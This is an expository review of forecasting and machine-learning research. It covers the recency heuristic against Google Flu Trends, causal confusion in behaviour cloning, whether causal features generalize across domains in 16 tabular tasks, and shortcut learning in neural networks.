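The Friday figure was also provisional, because some providers report late and the CDC revises its figures for weeks afterwards. The main comparison used the final figures, which no forecaster had at the time. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeated it with the first published figures, the heuristic still had a lower error than Google, 0.27 against 0.42, but its lead was smaller than in the main comparison. This rerun leaves out most of the summers of 2007, 2008 and 2010, for which they had no first figures. In some of those weeks, there may have been no new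 figure for the heuristic to repeat.

### Simplicity or adaptability

The econometrician Jennifer Castle accepts the result but rejects the explanation in Castle (2021), *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, one of the commentaries the journal printed alongside the comparison. She argues that the heuristic did better because it adapts to change, and that a complex model can be built to adapt too.

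Her argument starts from a quantity that varies around a mean μ until the mean jumps, unannounced, to μ*. A model that has learned the old mean will now miss by about μ* − μ every week until someone updates it. The heuristic also misses in the week of the jump, but a week later it is already predicting from the new level. The price is extra noise, because last week's figure contains a random error of its own. If these weekly errors are independent with variance σ², the expected squared errors are:

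| | Before the jump | From the second week after it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the old mean | σ² | σ² + (μ* − μ)² |
| Repeating last week's figure | 2σ² | 2σ² |

The heuristic is therefore worse while the mean stays the same, but better after the mean jumps by more than σ. Suppose σ is 0.3 percentage points and the mean goes from 2% to 4%. The old-mean model's squared error rises from 0.09 to 4.09, while the heuristic's stays at 0.18.

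Predicting a constant mean is about as simple as forecasting gets, so simplicity can't be what makes the heuristic robust. Katsikopoulos and colleagues' own results support Castle. They also tested a rule that repeats the figure from a year earlier, which uses one data point and has nothing to fit. Its error was 0.73, nearly twice Google's, and it missed the swine flu.

Castle's argument that strict selection can prevent overfitting is less convincing. With 10,000 irrelevant candidates and a significance level of 0.0001, only one gets through on average. With Google's 50 million candidates, the same level would let through 5,000. Basketball searches would pass a far stricter test because they rise and fall with the flu every winter, but that correlation would fail if the flu broke out at another time of year.

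Ben Taieb and Taylor, in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, argue that results for a single time series are a weak basis for general conclusions about complex models. They recommend testing "global" models, which learn from many series at once, such as the spread of a disease in different regions. Learning from many series lets these models be more complex with less risk of overfitting. They also question the argument from bias and variance, because some large neural networks fit their training data exactly and still predict well. Health officials also can't tell from a single predicted number how uncertain it is.

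### Following the trend

Castle also points out that the heuristic must fail while an epidemic is growing exponentially. If the share of visits doubles every week, last week's figure is always half of what it should be. In their *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), Katsikopoulos and colleagues offer a second rule, the trend-recency heuristic, which predicts that the latest change will repeat itself:

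pₜ = oₜ₋₁ + (oₜ₋₁ − oₜ₋₂)

When flu doubles every week, the trend rule predicts three quarters of the actual figure. It will overshoot when the epidemic starts to decline, so a forecaster may prefer to add only a fraction a of the latest change. Setting a to 0 gives the recency heuristic, and setting it to 1 gives the trend rule. The researchers estimated the best value from 2004 to 2007 data as 0.44. But when they tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 on the test period, the mean absolute error ranged only from 0.172 to 0.198. The trend therefore adds little for ordinary flu, though it would matter more in an epidemic that grows faster.

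On the main dispute, the reply accepts Castle's analysis of the jump and agrees that global models are worth testing. But it frames the issue in terms of ecological rationality rather than adaptability. Ecological rationality is the study of which decision rules succeed in which environments and why. The reply argues that adaptability is a property of one model, whereas the practical problem is choosing a model for a given situation. It adds that neither strict selection nor averaging several models can handle an unexpected shock.

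### How much of the past to ignore

Once a forecaster had last week's figure, ignoring the older ones made little difference to accuracy. Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested this with a regression that, like the heuristic, predicts from last week's figure, but re-estimates its two parameters every week. Over the eight years the regression was as accurate as the heuristic, and with the first published figures its mean error was slightly smaller, 0.24 against 0.27.

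Until 2014, Google's engineers chose not to feed recent CDC reports into the model, although these were the best available cue to the next report. This made its estimates less accurate. Lazer and colleagues found that in the 2013–14 season, Google's estimates alone had a mean error of 0.211, while a model that combined them with CDC figures, Google's own recent errors and the time of year had a mean error of 0.085. Thirty weeks are too few to rule out chance in the national result, but the improvement across the regions was statistically significant. Kandula and Shaman found that correcting Google's estimates with recent CDC figures cut the mean squared error by 44%, even when the very inaccurate 2012–13 season was excluded. The searches did contain useful information, which the recency heuristic ignores.

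Google estimated flu levels using a relation between searches and illness learned from old data, and the estimates became less accurate when that relation changed. A forecaster can avoid this problem by relearning the relation from recent weeks only. Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, tested this approach on 2010 to 2013, using revised official figures. Adding Google's estimates to past CDC figures lowered the mean error by between 16.0% and 52.7%, depending on how many weeks the model learned from. The combined model's median error was 0.082 percentage points when it learned from only the last four weeks, and between 0.067 and 0.075 when it learned from 8, 16 or 32. Four weeks of history were therefore too few, even though the relation can change over time.

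## The imitation-learned driver and the brake light

Google's flu estimates went wrong when people changed what they searched for. A system that acts can make its own cues unreliable, because its actions affect what it observes next. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) shows how this happens to programs that learn by copying an expert, and why they sometimes do better with less information.

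These programs learn by behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. An expert, either a person or another program, performs a task while a computer records what the expert observes and does at each moment. A network then learns to predict the action from the observation, much as an image classifier learns to predict a label from a picture. If xₜ is the observation at moment t, aₜ the expert's action and π the network, training looks for the π with the smallest

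average of loss(π(xₜ), aₜ) over all recorded moments

where the loss measures how far the prediction is from what the expert did. In use, the prediction becomes the action. Researchers call a rule that turns observations into actions a policy.

### A policy that waits for its own brake light

The paper's best-known example is an illustration, not an experiment. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. Model A receives the view through the windshield plus the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Model B receives the same picture with the dashboard blanked out. Both predict the recorded actions well. On the road, model B brakes for pedestrians. Model A does not, because model A has learned to brake when the light is on.

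Some invented numbers show how model A can have such a low training error. Suppose the recordings contain an hour of driving at 10 frames per second, or 36,000 frames, and the driver brakes 100 times for three seconds each. In each frame, the light shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each braking period and the first frame after it, or 200 frames in total. It is right 99.4% of the time and would do equally well on held-out recordings of the same driver. But its errors include all 100 frames in which the driver starts to brake. When model A drives, the light is off, so the model doesn't brake and the light stays off.

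De Haan and colleagues call this failure causal confusion, or "causal misidentification" in the final version of the paper. It occurs when a cloned policy fails because it has misidentified the causes of the expert's actions. The brake light is an effect of braking, and it predicts the next action only because a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. That link held during training because a human controlled the brake, but in deployment the model's own actions control the light. A model that predicts from a table of records doesn't face this feedback, since its predictions don't alter the next row.

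### What happened when researchers added the previous action

De Haan and colleagues used five simulated tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock its way up a hill; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and the Atari video games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs that had learned the tasks from rewards. In one version of each task, the learner also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a small symbol on the game screen. The other version left out the symbol or replaced the number with random noise.

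All the policies predicted held-out expert actions with almost no error. Yet those that received the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never matched them. In Pong, the policy with the symbol predicted the expert's moves better than the policy without it, but scored −4, while the other scored 15.

*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on 15 Atari games with human players as the experts. Adding the symbol lowered the cloned policy's score in every game. The loss ranged from 1% in Freeway to 64% in DemonAttack, with a median of about 25%.

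The researchers planted the misleading cue in these tests, but de Haan and colleagues also point to a more natural case, an experiment by Wang and others in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A driving policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than one that didn't, but it covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision figures varied widely, and the comparison doesn't show how the policy used the past positions. Copying its own previous action is a plausible explanation, but Wang's team did not test it.

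### Finding the right mask

De Haan and colleagues wanted a method that finds which inputs to hide when, unlike in the brake-light example, nobody knows which input is misleading. Their method first trains one network to work with every possible mask. A mask G assigns a one or a zero to each input, and a zero hides that input. At each training step, the computer draws a random mask, and the network predicts the expert's action from the inputs that remain visible. The network also receives the mask, so it can distinguish a hidden input from one whose value is zero.

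The next step is to find out which mask works, and one way is to act:

1. Draw a mask and run the policy with it for one episode, such as one game.
2. Record the total reward.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the reward from the mask, with one weight per input.
4. Draw the next mask, favouring inputs with high weights, and repeat.
5. At the end, keep the inputs with positive weights and hide the rest.

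Suppose the driver has two inputs, the road and the brake light, and earns a reward of 10 with only the road visible, 2 with both visible and 0 otherwise. Showing the road raises the average reward from 0 to 6, so its weight is 6. Showing the light lowers the average from 5 to 1, so its weight is −4. The method keeps the road and hides the light.

The researchers' other way is to collect the situations where the differently masked policies disagree most and ask the expert what they would do there. They then favour the masks whose policies agree with the expert's answers.

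An Atari image has too many pixels to mask one by one, and a single pixel means little. The researchers therefore used another network to compress each image into 30 numbers, or 50 for UpNDown, that ideally describe separate things such as the ball and the paddle. Thirty inputs allow over a billion masks, but the regression has only 30 weights to learn. The first version of the paper by de Haan and colleagues gives these scores:

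| Policy | Pong | Enduro | UpNDown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image, no symbol | 15.0 | 39.5 | 80.9 |
| Full image, with symbol | −4.0 | 30.5 | 24.8 |
| Compressed image, no symbol | 12.3 | 36.7 | 54.5 |
| Compressed image, with symbol | −4.0 | 28.2 | 24.0 |
| With symbol, mask chosen by acting | 11.6 | 32.4 | 66.3 |
| With symbol, random masks in training only | −8.3 | 28.2 | 40.4 |

Choosing a mask recovered nearly all of the lost performance in Pong and about half in Enduro. The last row is a dropout baseline, which trains with random masks but shows the network the full input when it is used. In Pong, dropout did worse than no remedy, so the gain came from finding the right mask rather than from training with many masks.

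In MountainCar and Hopper, both ways of searching found the correct mask, and searching by acting took only tens of episodes. GAIL, which trains a policy until its behaviour is hard to tell from the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. DAgger, which repeatedly asks the expert what to do in situations the learner reaches, needed hundreds of queries for MountainCar and tens of thousands for Hopper. But asking the expert to choose between masks didn't work in the Atari games. The researchers suspect that agreement with the expert imperfectly predicts a high score.

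The recordings alone could not have revealed the mask. In MountainCar, the two inputs that the expert used shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with its actions, while the misleading input shared 0.65. A standard statistical test for causes checks whether an input still carries information once the previous state and action are known. All three inputs fell below 0.03 bits on this test. It would have rejected the real causes too, because the car's position and speed follow exactly from the previous state and action.

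Another way to get the missing knowledge is to start the expert from many randomly chosen states, as Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) do in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*. There is no previous action at the first moment of a run, so an input that only indicates the previous action cannot depend on the starting state. Their method hides an input if no part of the starting state is statistically linked both to that input and to the expert's actions. They prove that, under certain assumptions and with unlimited data, this never hides an input the expert uses.

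Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded where their players looked and trained the network to focus on the same parts of the screen. In the games with the symbol, this raised scores by an average of 27% over plain cloning. But in 11 of the 15 games, the network scored lower than a plain clone that had never received the symbol.

### What a mask can take away

All these methods assume that the useful and the misleading information arrive in separate inputs. De Haan and colleagues tested this assumption by mixing MountainCar's three inputs so that each new input contained some of all three. The average score fell from −137 to −145 when they chose the mask by acting, and from −140 to −165 when they asked the expert. The search is also harder in larger systems. The robot policy in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) encodes each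 image as 153,600 numbers, far too many to try every mask.

Roboticists often choose the mask by reasoning instead. Many robots receive camera images along with readings of their own arm position. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) taught a robot to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 cm high. A policy that received the position readings succeeded in all 30 trials at that height but in none at 72 or 90 cm. Without the readings, the robot succeeded in all 30 trials at 72 cm and 17 of 30 at 90 cm. The readings clearly caused the failures, because the first policy also succeeded every time when the researchers shifted the readings to compensate for the table height.

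Removing the readings worked only because the cameras could replace them. Two wide-angle cameras on the robot's wrist raised the number of successes at 90 cm from 17 to 29. With no wrist camera, the success rate at new heights was 22%. The policy also had to output movements relative to the hand's current position. When it output absolute positions instead, it failed every time at new heights.

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, studied a different kind of system and found that a large robot model's proposed action is worth hiding from the small module that corrects it. They keep the large model fixed and train the module whenever a human operator takes over. If the model proposes action b and the human does h, the module learns the difference h − b, which the robot then adds to b. If the module sees b, it can simply copy it with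 a minus sign, and then has to work out h from the camera images by itself. Adding b cancels the −b, so the robot acts on the module's estimate of h and makes no use of the large model's skill.

In a simulated task, the large model alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. The correction module raised this to 95.0% when it received only the size of the proposed movement, but lowered it to 40.0% when it received the proposed action itself. On a real robot that plugs connectors into sockets, the version that didn't receive the proposed action raised successes from 3 to 16 out of 30. Guo and colleagues call the problem causal confusion, although the proposed action, unlike the brake light, isn't an effect of the expert's action.

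### When the policy needs the past

A driver doesn't need to see the brake light, but some tasks can't be done without information about earlier actions. In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave a robot the task of putting two handfuls of marshmallows in a bowl and then pressing a button. A policy that received only the current image sometimes pressed the button after one handful. A policy that also received past images sometimes went through the motion of dropping marshmallows with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration.

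Across four such tasks, the policy without history succeeded 14.4% of the time and the one with full history 12.8%. The researchers then used a general-purpose AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, to pick out the few past images that mattered, such as the moment a drawer opened. With these images, the success rate rose to 53.6%. This selection is still a mask, and it depends on outside knowledge because a person has to specify what kind of event Gemini should look for in each task.

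Mark and colleagues attribute the poor performance of full-history policies to a shortage of varied demonstrations. On a task with coffee mugs, the full-history policy caught up once it had enough of these demonstrations. The invented driving data above suggest a possible reason. With enough recordings, even the rare frames in which the driver starts to brake become numerous, and a network that fits them all must learn to brake for pedestrians when the light is off. Guo and colleagues mention researchers who reject the causal explanation altogether and blame the way a policy's own errors change the situations it encounters. On that view, the natural remedy is to collect expert actions in those situations, as DAgger does, without changing the inputs.

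Changing the training data can also work when the misleading cue is unrelated to past actions. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book out horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls mostly occurred in front of a white background, and the robot learned to choose based on the background colour. It succeeded in 44% of tests against white. The researchers traced the failures to particular demonstrations and rebalanced the data, which raised success to 84% without hiding the background.

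The problem remains open for self-driving cars. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), a system can reach competitive driving scores using only the car's own motion and its navigation instructions. Hiding the motion would be a poor remedy, since a driver needs to know the car's speed. The system in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) instead makes one plan from the surroundings alone and uses the car's motion only in a separate branch.

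## Causal features against all features in 16 prediction tasks

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compared causal features with all features on 16 data sets about health, work, education, social benefits and politics. Causal features alone did not predict better in a new population on any of them. The comparison tests a general remedy suggested by the cloned driver, which was misled by the brake light because the light was an effect of braking and not a cause. The remedy is to predict an outcome only from its causes.

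### Why causes were expected to transfer

Suppose a model learns to predict an outcome in one domain, such as one region of a country, and someone then uses it in another. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) points out that a modeller with no data from the new domain has to assume that something stays the same. The causal proposal is to assume that the mechanism producing the outcome stays the same. If smoking contributes to diabetes in one region, it should also do so in another, even if people there smoke more.

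Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, define the property that the proposal relies on. A set of features I is invariant between a source domain P and a target domain Q if

P(Y | X_I) = Q(Y | X_I)

In words, people with the same values on those features have the same distribution of outcomes in P and Q, so a model can learn this distribution in P and use it in Q. The complete set of direct causes is invariant if the mechanism behind Y stays fixed and no hidden factor affects both the causes and Y. Other sets can be invariant too.

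Their example is a simplified model of skin cancer with two causes, X₁ and X₂, and two symptoms, X₃ and X₄:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise
X₃ = Y + noise + t
X₄ = Y + noise

Each noise term has variance 1. The shift t is zero in the source and positive in the target, so one symptom reads too high there. The averages of the two causes move as well, but that does no harm to a model that sees both. With unlimited source data, the expected squared errors are:

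| Features used | Error in the source | Error in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 | 1 |
| Both causes and X₄ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All four | 1/3 | 1/3 + t²/9 |

The sum of the two causes gives one estimate of Y, and each of the two symptoms gives another. All three estimates are equally noisy. A model with all four features averages them, which cuts the squared error to a third of what a single estimate would give. But if one estimate is off by t, the average is off by t/3, which adds t²/9 to the squared error.

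Using all four features is best until t reaches about 1.22. Beyond that, dropping X₃ and keeping X₄, which is an effect of the disease but a stable one, is best. Using only the causes is never best, but it beats using all four features once t passes about 2.45.

As Nastl and Hardt explain, the theorem in favour of causal features guarantees them the smallest worst-case error when the features may shift by any amount and the data include every cause. A different set of features may still have a smaller error under the shift that actually happens.

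### The 16 tasks

Nastl and Hardt took 14 of their tasks from TableShift, a collection of data sets for testing models under distribution shift, and added two others. They sorted the features by consulting published research and a medical practitioner. For diabetes, the groups looked like this:

- Causal features almost certainly affect the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects them. These were education, former smoking, sex and marital status.
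- Arguably causal features include the causal ones and add those that plausibly affect the outcome, even if it may also affect them. Obesity can lead to diabetes, for example, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain.
- Anti-causal features are effects of the outcome. Diabetes raises the risk of high blood pressure and stroke, and the cost of treatment encourages people to get health insurance.

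A strict causal selection throws away most of the data, as these four tasks show:

| Task | What separates the domains | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Race | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income above $56,000 | US region | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Food stamps | US region | 28 | 25 | 12 |
| Death in hospital | Type of insurance | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

For each feature set, the researchers trained 12 or 23 kinds of model, including boosted decision trees and neural networks, and tried 50 settings of each. They chose the settings that worked best on held-back data from the training domains, then tested those models on the new domain. They trained about 42,000 models for the main results.

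In all 16 tasks, allowing for statistical error, the models with all features had the highest accuracy both in the training domains and in the new one. The models with arguably causal features came next, and those with causal features came last. In seven tasks, accuracy also fell less from the training domains to the new one with all features than with causal features. Accuracy fell less with causal features only for death in hospital, where the causal models predicted the more common outcome. In seven of the 16 tasks, the causal models essentially always predicted the more common outcome.

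The size of the advantage varied widely across tasks. In Nastl and Hardt's plots for diabetes, the best models for every feature set, and even a constant guess, score between about 82% and 84% in the new domain. The range is about 94.5% to 96.5% for unemployment and roughly 60% to 80% for income, so the choice of features mattered much more for income.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) reports average accuracies in new domains for tasks from the same collection, using the same sorting. Its models had randomly chosen settings, not tuned ones. The Group DRO method trains for the worst-performing domain.

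| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

Most of the gain comes from the first features added to the strictly causal ones. Adding the remaining features helps XGBoost by only 0.3 points and slightly hurts the neural network and Group DRO. The evidence against using only strictly causal features is therefore much stronger than the evidence for using all features. Nastl and Hardt compared the best models they found for each feature set, which hides these differences between methods.

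They also checked whether a few mistakes in sorting the features could explain their result. For 14 tasks, they drew 500 random subsets of the features, and in 13 of them no subset did significantly better than the full set. The exception was predicting whether students at different schools answer a question correctly. Every subset that beat the full set lacked the feature that records which skill the question tests, such as rounding. The tested skill is clearly a cause of whether the student succeeds, but the mix of skills differed greatly between schools.

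Surprisingly, adding anti-causal features to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. On their own, the anti-causal features did no better than a constant guess in the training domains, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain.

### Invariant risk minimization

Instead of asking experts which features are causes, a modeller can look for relations that hold across several training domains. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) does this with a model in two parts. The first part, φ, turns the features into a new representation, and the second, f, is a simple classifier that predicts the outcome from it. Training looks for the φ and f with the smallest

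sum of the errors in all training domains

on the condition that f is the best possible classifier for that representation in every training domain at once. Suppose a symptom strongly indicates a disease in one hospital and only weakly in another. No single classifier that uses the symptom is best in both, so φ should leave it out.

Nastl and Hardt tested IRM on the eight tasks that had enough training domains. It did no better than standard models with the arguably causal features on any of them, and on three its accuracy was indistinguishable from that of a causal selection. In the averages from Reddy and colleagues, IRM with all features scored 12 points lower than XGBoost.

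The skin cancer example shows how IRM can fail even when the reasoning behind it is sound. Kostin and colleagues imagine two training domains that differ only in the average of X₁. The symptoms relate to the disease in the same way in both, so IRM keeps X₃ and produces the ordinary model that uses all four features. If X₃ then shifts in the target, the error can grow without limit. In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that methods of this kind have guarantees only under conditions that nobody can verify with a few training domains. For IRM and related methods, the condition is that the training domains together cover every combination of causal and spurious factors.

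An older method, invariant causal prediction, tests every subset of features for invariance across the training domains and keeps only the features that all the passing subsets share. In the same example it keeps only X₁, a true cause. A model that uses only X₁ also fails in the target domain, because it doesn't include X₂, which has changed there.

### The reply: some "causal" features had shifted

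Something similar may have happened in the 16 tasks. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) examines the original study's plots of how much each feature's relation to the outcome changed between domains. It covers the three tasks where causal features had done worst compared with all features: income, public health coverage and voting. The relation had changed a lot for several features on the causal list, including birthplace and race for income, and age, cognitive difficulty and vision difficulty for health coverage. The changes for the two difficulty features are unsurprising, since the domains in that task are people with and without disabilities. For many of the non-causal features, the relation had changed little or not at all.

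Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the sorting was wrong or unmeasured factors affected both the features and the outcome. They think the study shows that the causal theory's assumptions did not hold in these data, and that it doesn't test whether causal predictors generalize when those assumptions do hold. Nastl and Hardt had already said that their results don't contradict the theory and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in such data, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Machlanski and colleagues also object that the original study didn't check whether the features were stable before using them. But checking stability in the new domain requires outcomes from that domain, which a modeller usually doesn't have, and checking it across training domains can miss the shift that matters, as it does in the skin cancer example.

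To show when causal features do win, the critics simulated data from

y = ax + s(b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ + …) + noise

where x is the causal feature, the r's are non-causal features, and the noise has variance 1. In training, s is 1. In the test, s is either 1, so the non-causal weights stay as they were, or −1, so all of them reverse. A linear regression on all features won when s was 1, and a regression on x alone won when s was −1.

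To illustrate what happens between these extremes, suppose there are four independent non-causal features, each with variance 1 and a weight of 0.5, and unlimited training data. As in the one-cue example at the start, using a feature whose weight has reversed adds four times as much squared error as leaving it out (1 against 0.25).

| Non-causal weights that reverse | Error with x alone | Error with all features |
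|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| One of four | 2 | 2 |
| Two of four | 2 | 3 |
| All four | 2 | 5 |

With equal weights, using all features is better as long as fewer than a quarter of the non-causal ones reverse. This fits the critics' explanation of the 16 tasks, where most non-causal features were stable. The simulation provides little evidence about causation itself, though, because the r's enter the formula for y in the same way as x and differ from it only in that their weights can change.

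Nastl and Hardt ran simulations with a known causal structure and shifts of increasing size. Using all features gave the best accuracy in the new domain unless the shift was large and affected only the anti-causal features.

### How non-causal features can replace a missing cause

Reddy and colleagues go further and argue that non-causal features help because they carry information about unmeasured causes. For example, a state's economic policies affect both household income and who receives food stamps, but the data don't include those policies. When the policies differ between states, so does the relation between income and food stamps.

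One of their simulations shows how badly this can mislead a model. A hidden factor U affects both the feature and the outcome:

X = 0.3U + noise
Y = X − 2U + noise

If U stays fixed, Y rises by one for each unit of X. But suppose the average of U is −2 in one training domain and 2 in the other. Then X averages −0.6 in the first domain and 0.6 in the second, while Y averages 3.4 and −3.4. A regression of Y on X in the pooled data therefore slopes steeply downwards, even though X is a cause of Y and the mechanism is the same in both domains.

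The researchers then added up to 20 features that depend on U but have no effect on Y. The model's error in new domains with different averages of U shrank as it received more of these features. Selecting only causal features would discard them all. In the real data, the survey year may play this role for income, because it carries information about the state of the economy. Nastl and Hardt found that removing the year clearly lowered accuracy in the new regions.

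This explanation is plausible, but the real data can't confirm it directly. Reddy and colleagues inferred hidden factors from several kinds of shift occurring together, and asked GPT-4o to list what those factors might be.

### What a few cases from the new domain can settle

In all these experiments, the modeller had to choose features without seeing outcomes from the new domain. Even a little evidence from conditions like those the model will face can change the choice of model. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, trained models on up to about ten million cases from each of eight data sets. When they tuned neural networks on data from the training domain, adding training data beyond a certain point made the networks better in that domain but worse under distribution shift on several of the data sets. When they tuned the networks on data closer to the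 test conditions, accuracy under shift generally held steady or improved as they added training data.

Kostin and colleagues worked out how many such cases a modeller needs to choose between feature sets. They assume plenty of source data and a small number, n, of target cases with known outcomes. Causal knowledge supplies a list of feature sets that may be invariant, and the modeller trains one linear model per set on the source data. Target risk is a model's expected squared error in the target. Knowing the list helps if the gap in target risk between the best candidate and the others is larger than roughly

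log(number of candidates) / n

The theorem leaves a constant unspecified. With that constant set to 1 and natural logarithms, the required gaps are:

| Labelled target cases | 2 candidates | 512 candidates | 512 candidates, simple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.014 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 0.006 | 0.08 |

The last column is for a modeller who simply picks the candidate with the lowest error on the target cases. The general guarantee for that method depends on the square root of log(candidates)/n, which shrinks much more slowly. The researchers' own procedure does better in four steps:

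1. Split the target cases in half and train an ordinary model on the first half.
2. Discard every candidate whose predictions are too far from that model's. If none remain, use that model.
3. On the second half, combine the remaining candidates into one averaged model and discard those too far from the average.
4. Repeat the third step until it discards nothing more, or would discard everything.

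The second step ensures that, even with a bad list, the result is never much worse than learning from the target cases alone.

In the skin cancer example, suppose the choice is between all four features and the set without X₃. At t = 3, their target risks are 1.33 and 0.5, and the gap of 0.83 is so large that the formula requires only one target case. At t = 1, using all four features is better by 0.056, and about 13 cases are needed. At t = 1.2, the gap is 0.007 and about 104 cases are needed, though a wrong choice would barely increase the risk. These figures are only a rough guide, partly because the theorem also requires a minimum number of target cases that grows with the number of features. In the researchers' simulations of this example, four target cases were too few to rule out the bad candidates at medium shifts, and eight worked much better.

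Kostin and colleagues also proved that with two candidates and fewer than about 1/gap target cases, no algorithm can reliably get the benefit of the better candidate, even with unlimited source data. It is still unknown whether the required number of target cases must also grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

A long list of candidate subsets is sometimes unavoidable. When the researchers predicted the activity of one gene from that of nine others, no subset of the nine passed the test for invariance across the training domains. They had to start from all 2⁹ = 512 subsets, as if they had no causal knowledge.

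### When discarding non-causal information pays

Dropping a non-causal feature helps when its relation to the outcome will change so much that keeping the feature would do more harm than good, and when the remaining features still predict well. The modeller also needs a way to know this beforehand, as someone did in a medical example that Nastl and Hardt mention. A model from the 1990s was meant to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. In the data, patients with asthma had a lower risk of death than other patients, but only because hospitals sent them to intensive care. If doctors used the model to send them home, they would lose the treatment that had lowered their risk. Ignoring asthma would stop the model from ranking these patients as especially safe, although it wouldn't show how they would fare at home.

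Knowledge about how data is collected can be just as useful. In another study that Nastl and Hardt describe, researchers trained models on hospital records from 2001 and 2002. When the hospital changed its record system in 2008, accuracy on the raw records dropped sharply. Accuracy held up well when the researchers first grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity together. This grouping kept each quantity but discarded how the hospital had recorded it.

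Without such knowledge, a modeller can favour stable features without requiring them to be causes. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) searches for feature sets whose error is low on average and varies little across training domains, and reports better predictions under shift than competing methods. *CAFE* (2026) builds new features using an approximate causal structure as a guide rather than a strict filter. On US census data, it kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of its performance when the researchers moved it from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. A method that built features from correlations did worse than the raw features in two of these three shifts.

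## Small transformers that learn an easy wrong rule

In the last section, people chose which features a model could use. A neural network usually receives all the features, and its training determines which ones it uses. Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, SGD takes a small batch of examples, calculates how each weight should change to reduce the error (the gradient), and moves all the weights slightly in that direction.

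In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues distinguish two properties that affect which features a network uses. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from its input. In artificial data, they made a shortcut more available by giving it a larger signal than the core feature.

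A model learns a feature faster when the feature's signal is larger. Suppose a model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and one feature is three times as large as the others. A gradient step changes its weight three times as much, and the larger input triples the effect again, so the feature's influence on the output grows nine times as fast. In a linear model this advantage fades, because the best weights compensate for the scale. Hermann and colleagues found that linear models had little bias toward the larger feature, while networks with even one nonlinear hidden layer had a lasting bias. When the shortcut's signal was 64 times as large as the core feature's, networks relied on the shortcut too heavily, even though it was right 85% of the time and the core feature was right 90% of the time.

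Availability matters in pictures too. When the researchers trained a network to recognise birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, shrinking the background or removing its colour helped it recognise birds on the "wrong" background.

Researchers call a network's tendency to learn simple rules its simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, joined handwritten digits to photographs, always a 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to classify the image. Shuffling the photographs between test images did not change the trained networks' accuracy, but shuffling the digits reduced it to chance. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), however, analyzes the networks' top-ranked components and reports that the networks do not ignore the photographs completely.

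### When more data changes the rule

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when a network will give up a simple rule for a better one. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + number of examples × extra bits per example

A rule takes few bits to describe if a network can learn it from few examples. Wrong or uncertain predictions add more bits. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and its predictions add half a bit per example, while the true rule takes 1,000 bits and its predictions add none. The shortcut then has the smaller total below 1,800 examples, and the true rule has the smaller total above that.

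Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured digits, where colour was the shortcut and shape the core feature. The training-set sizes at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes. But more data did not always help. When the images also carried complicated watermarks that predicted the label better than shape did, networks relied on shape at moderate sample sizes and switched to the watermarks with more data.

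Li and colleagues found that networks trained on similar coloured digits learned colour before shape. Smaller batches reduced the bias towards colour, while adding random noise to the images increased it.

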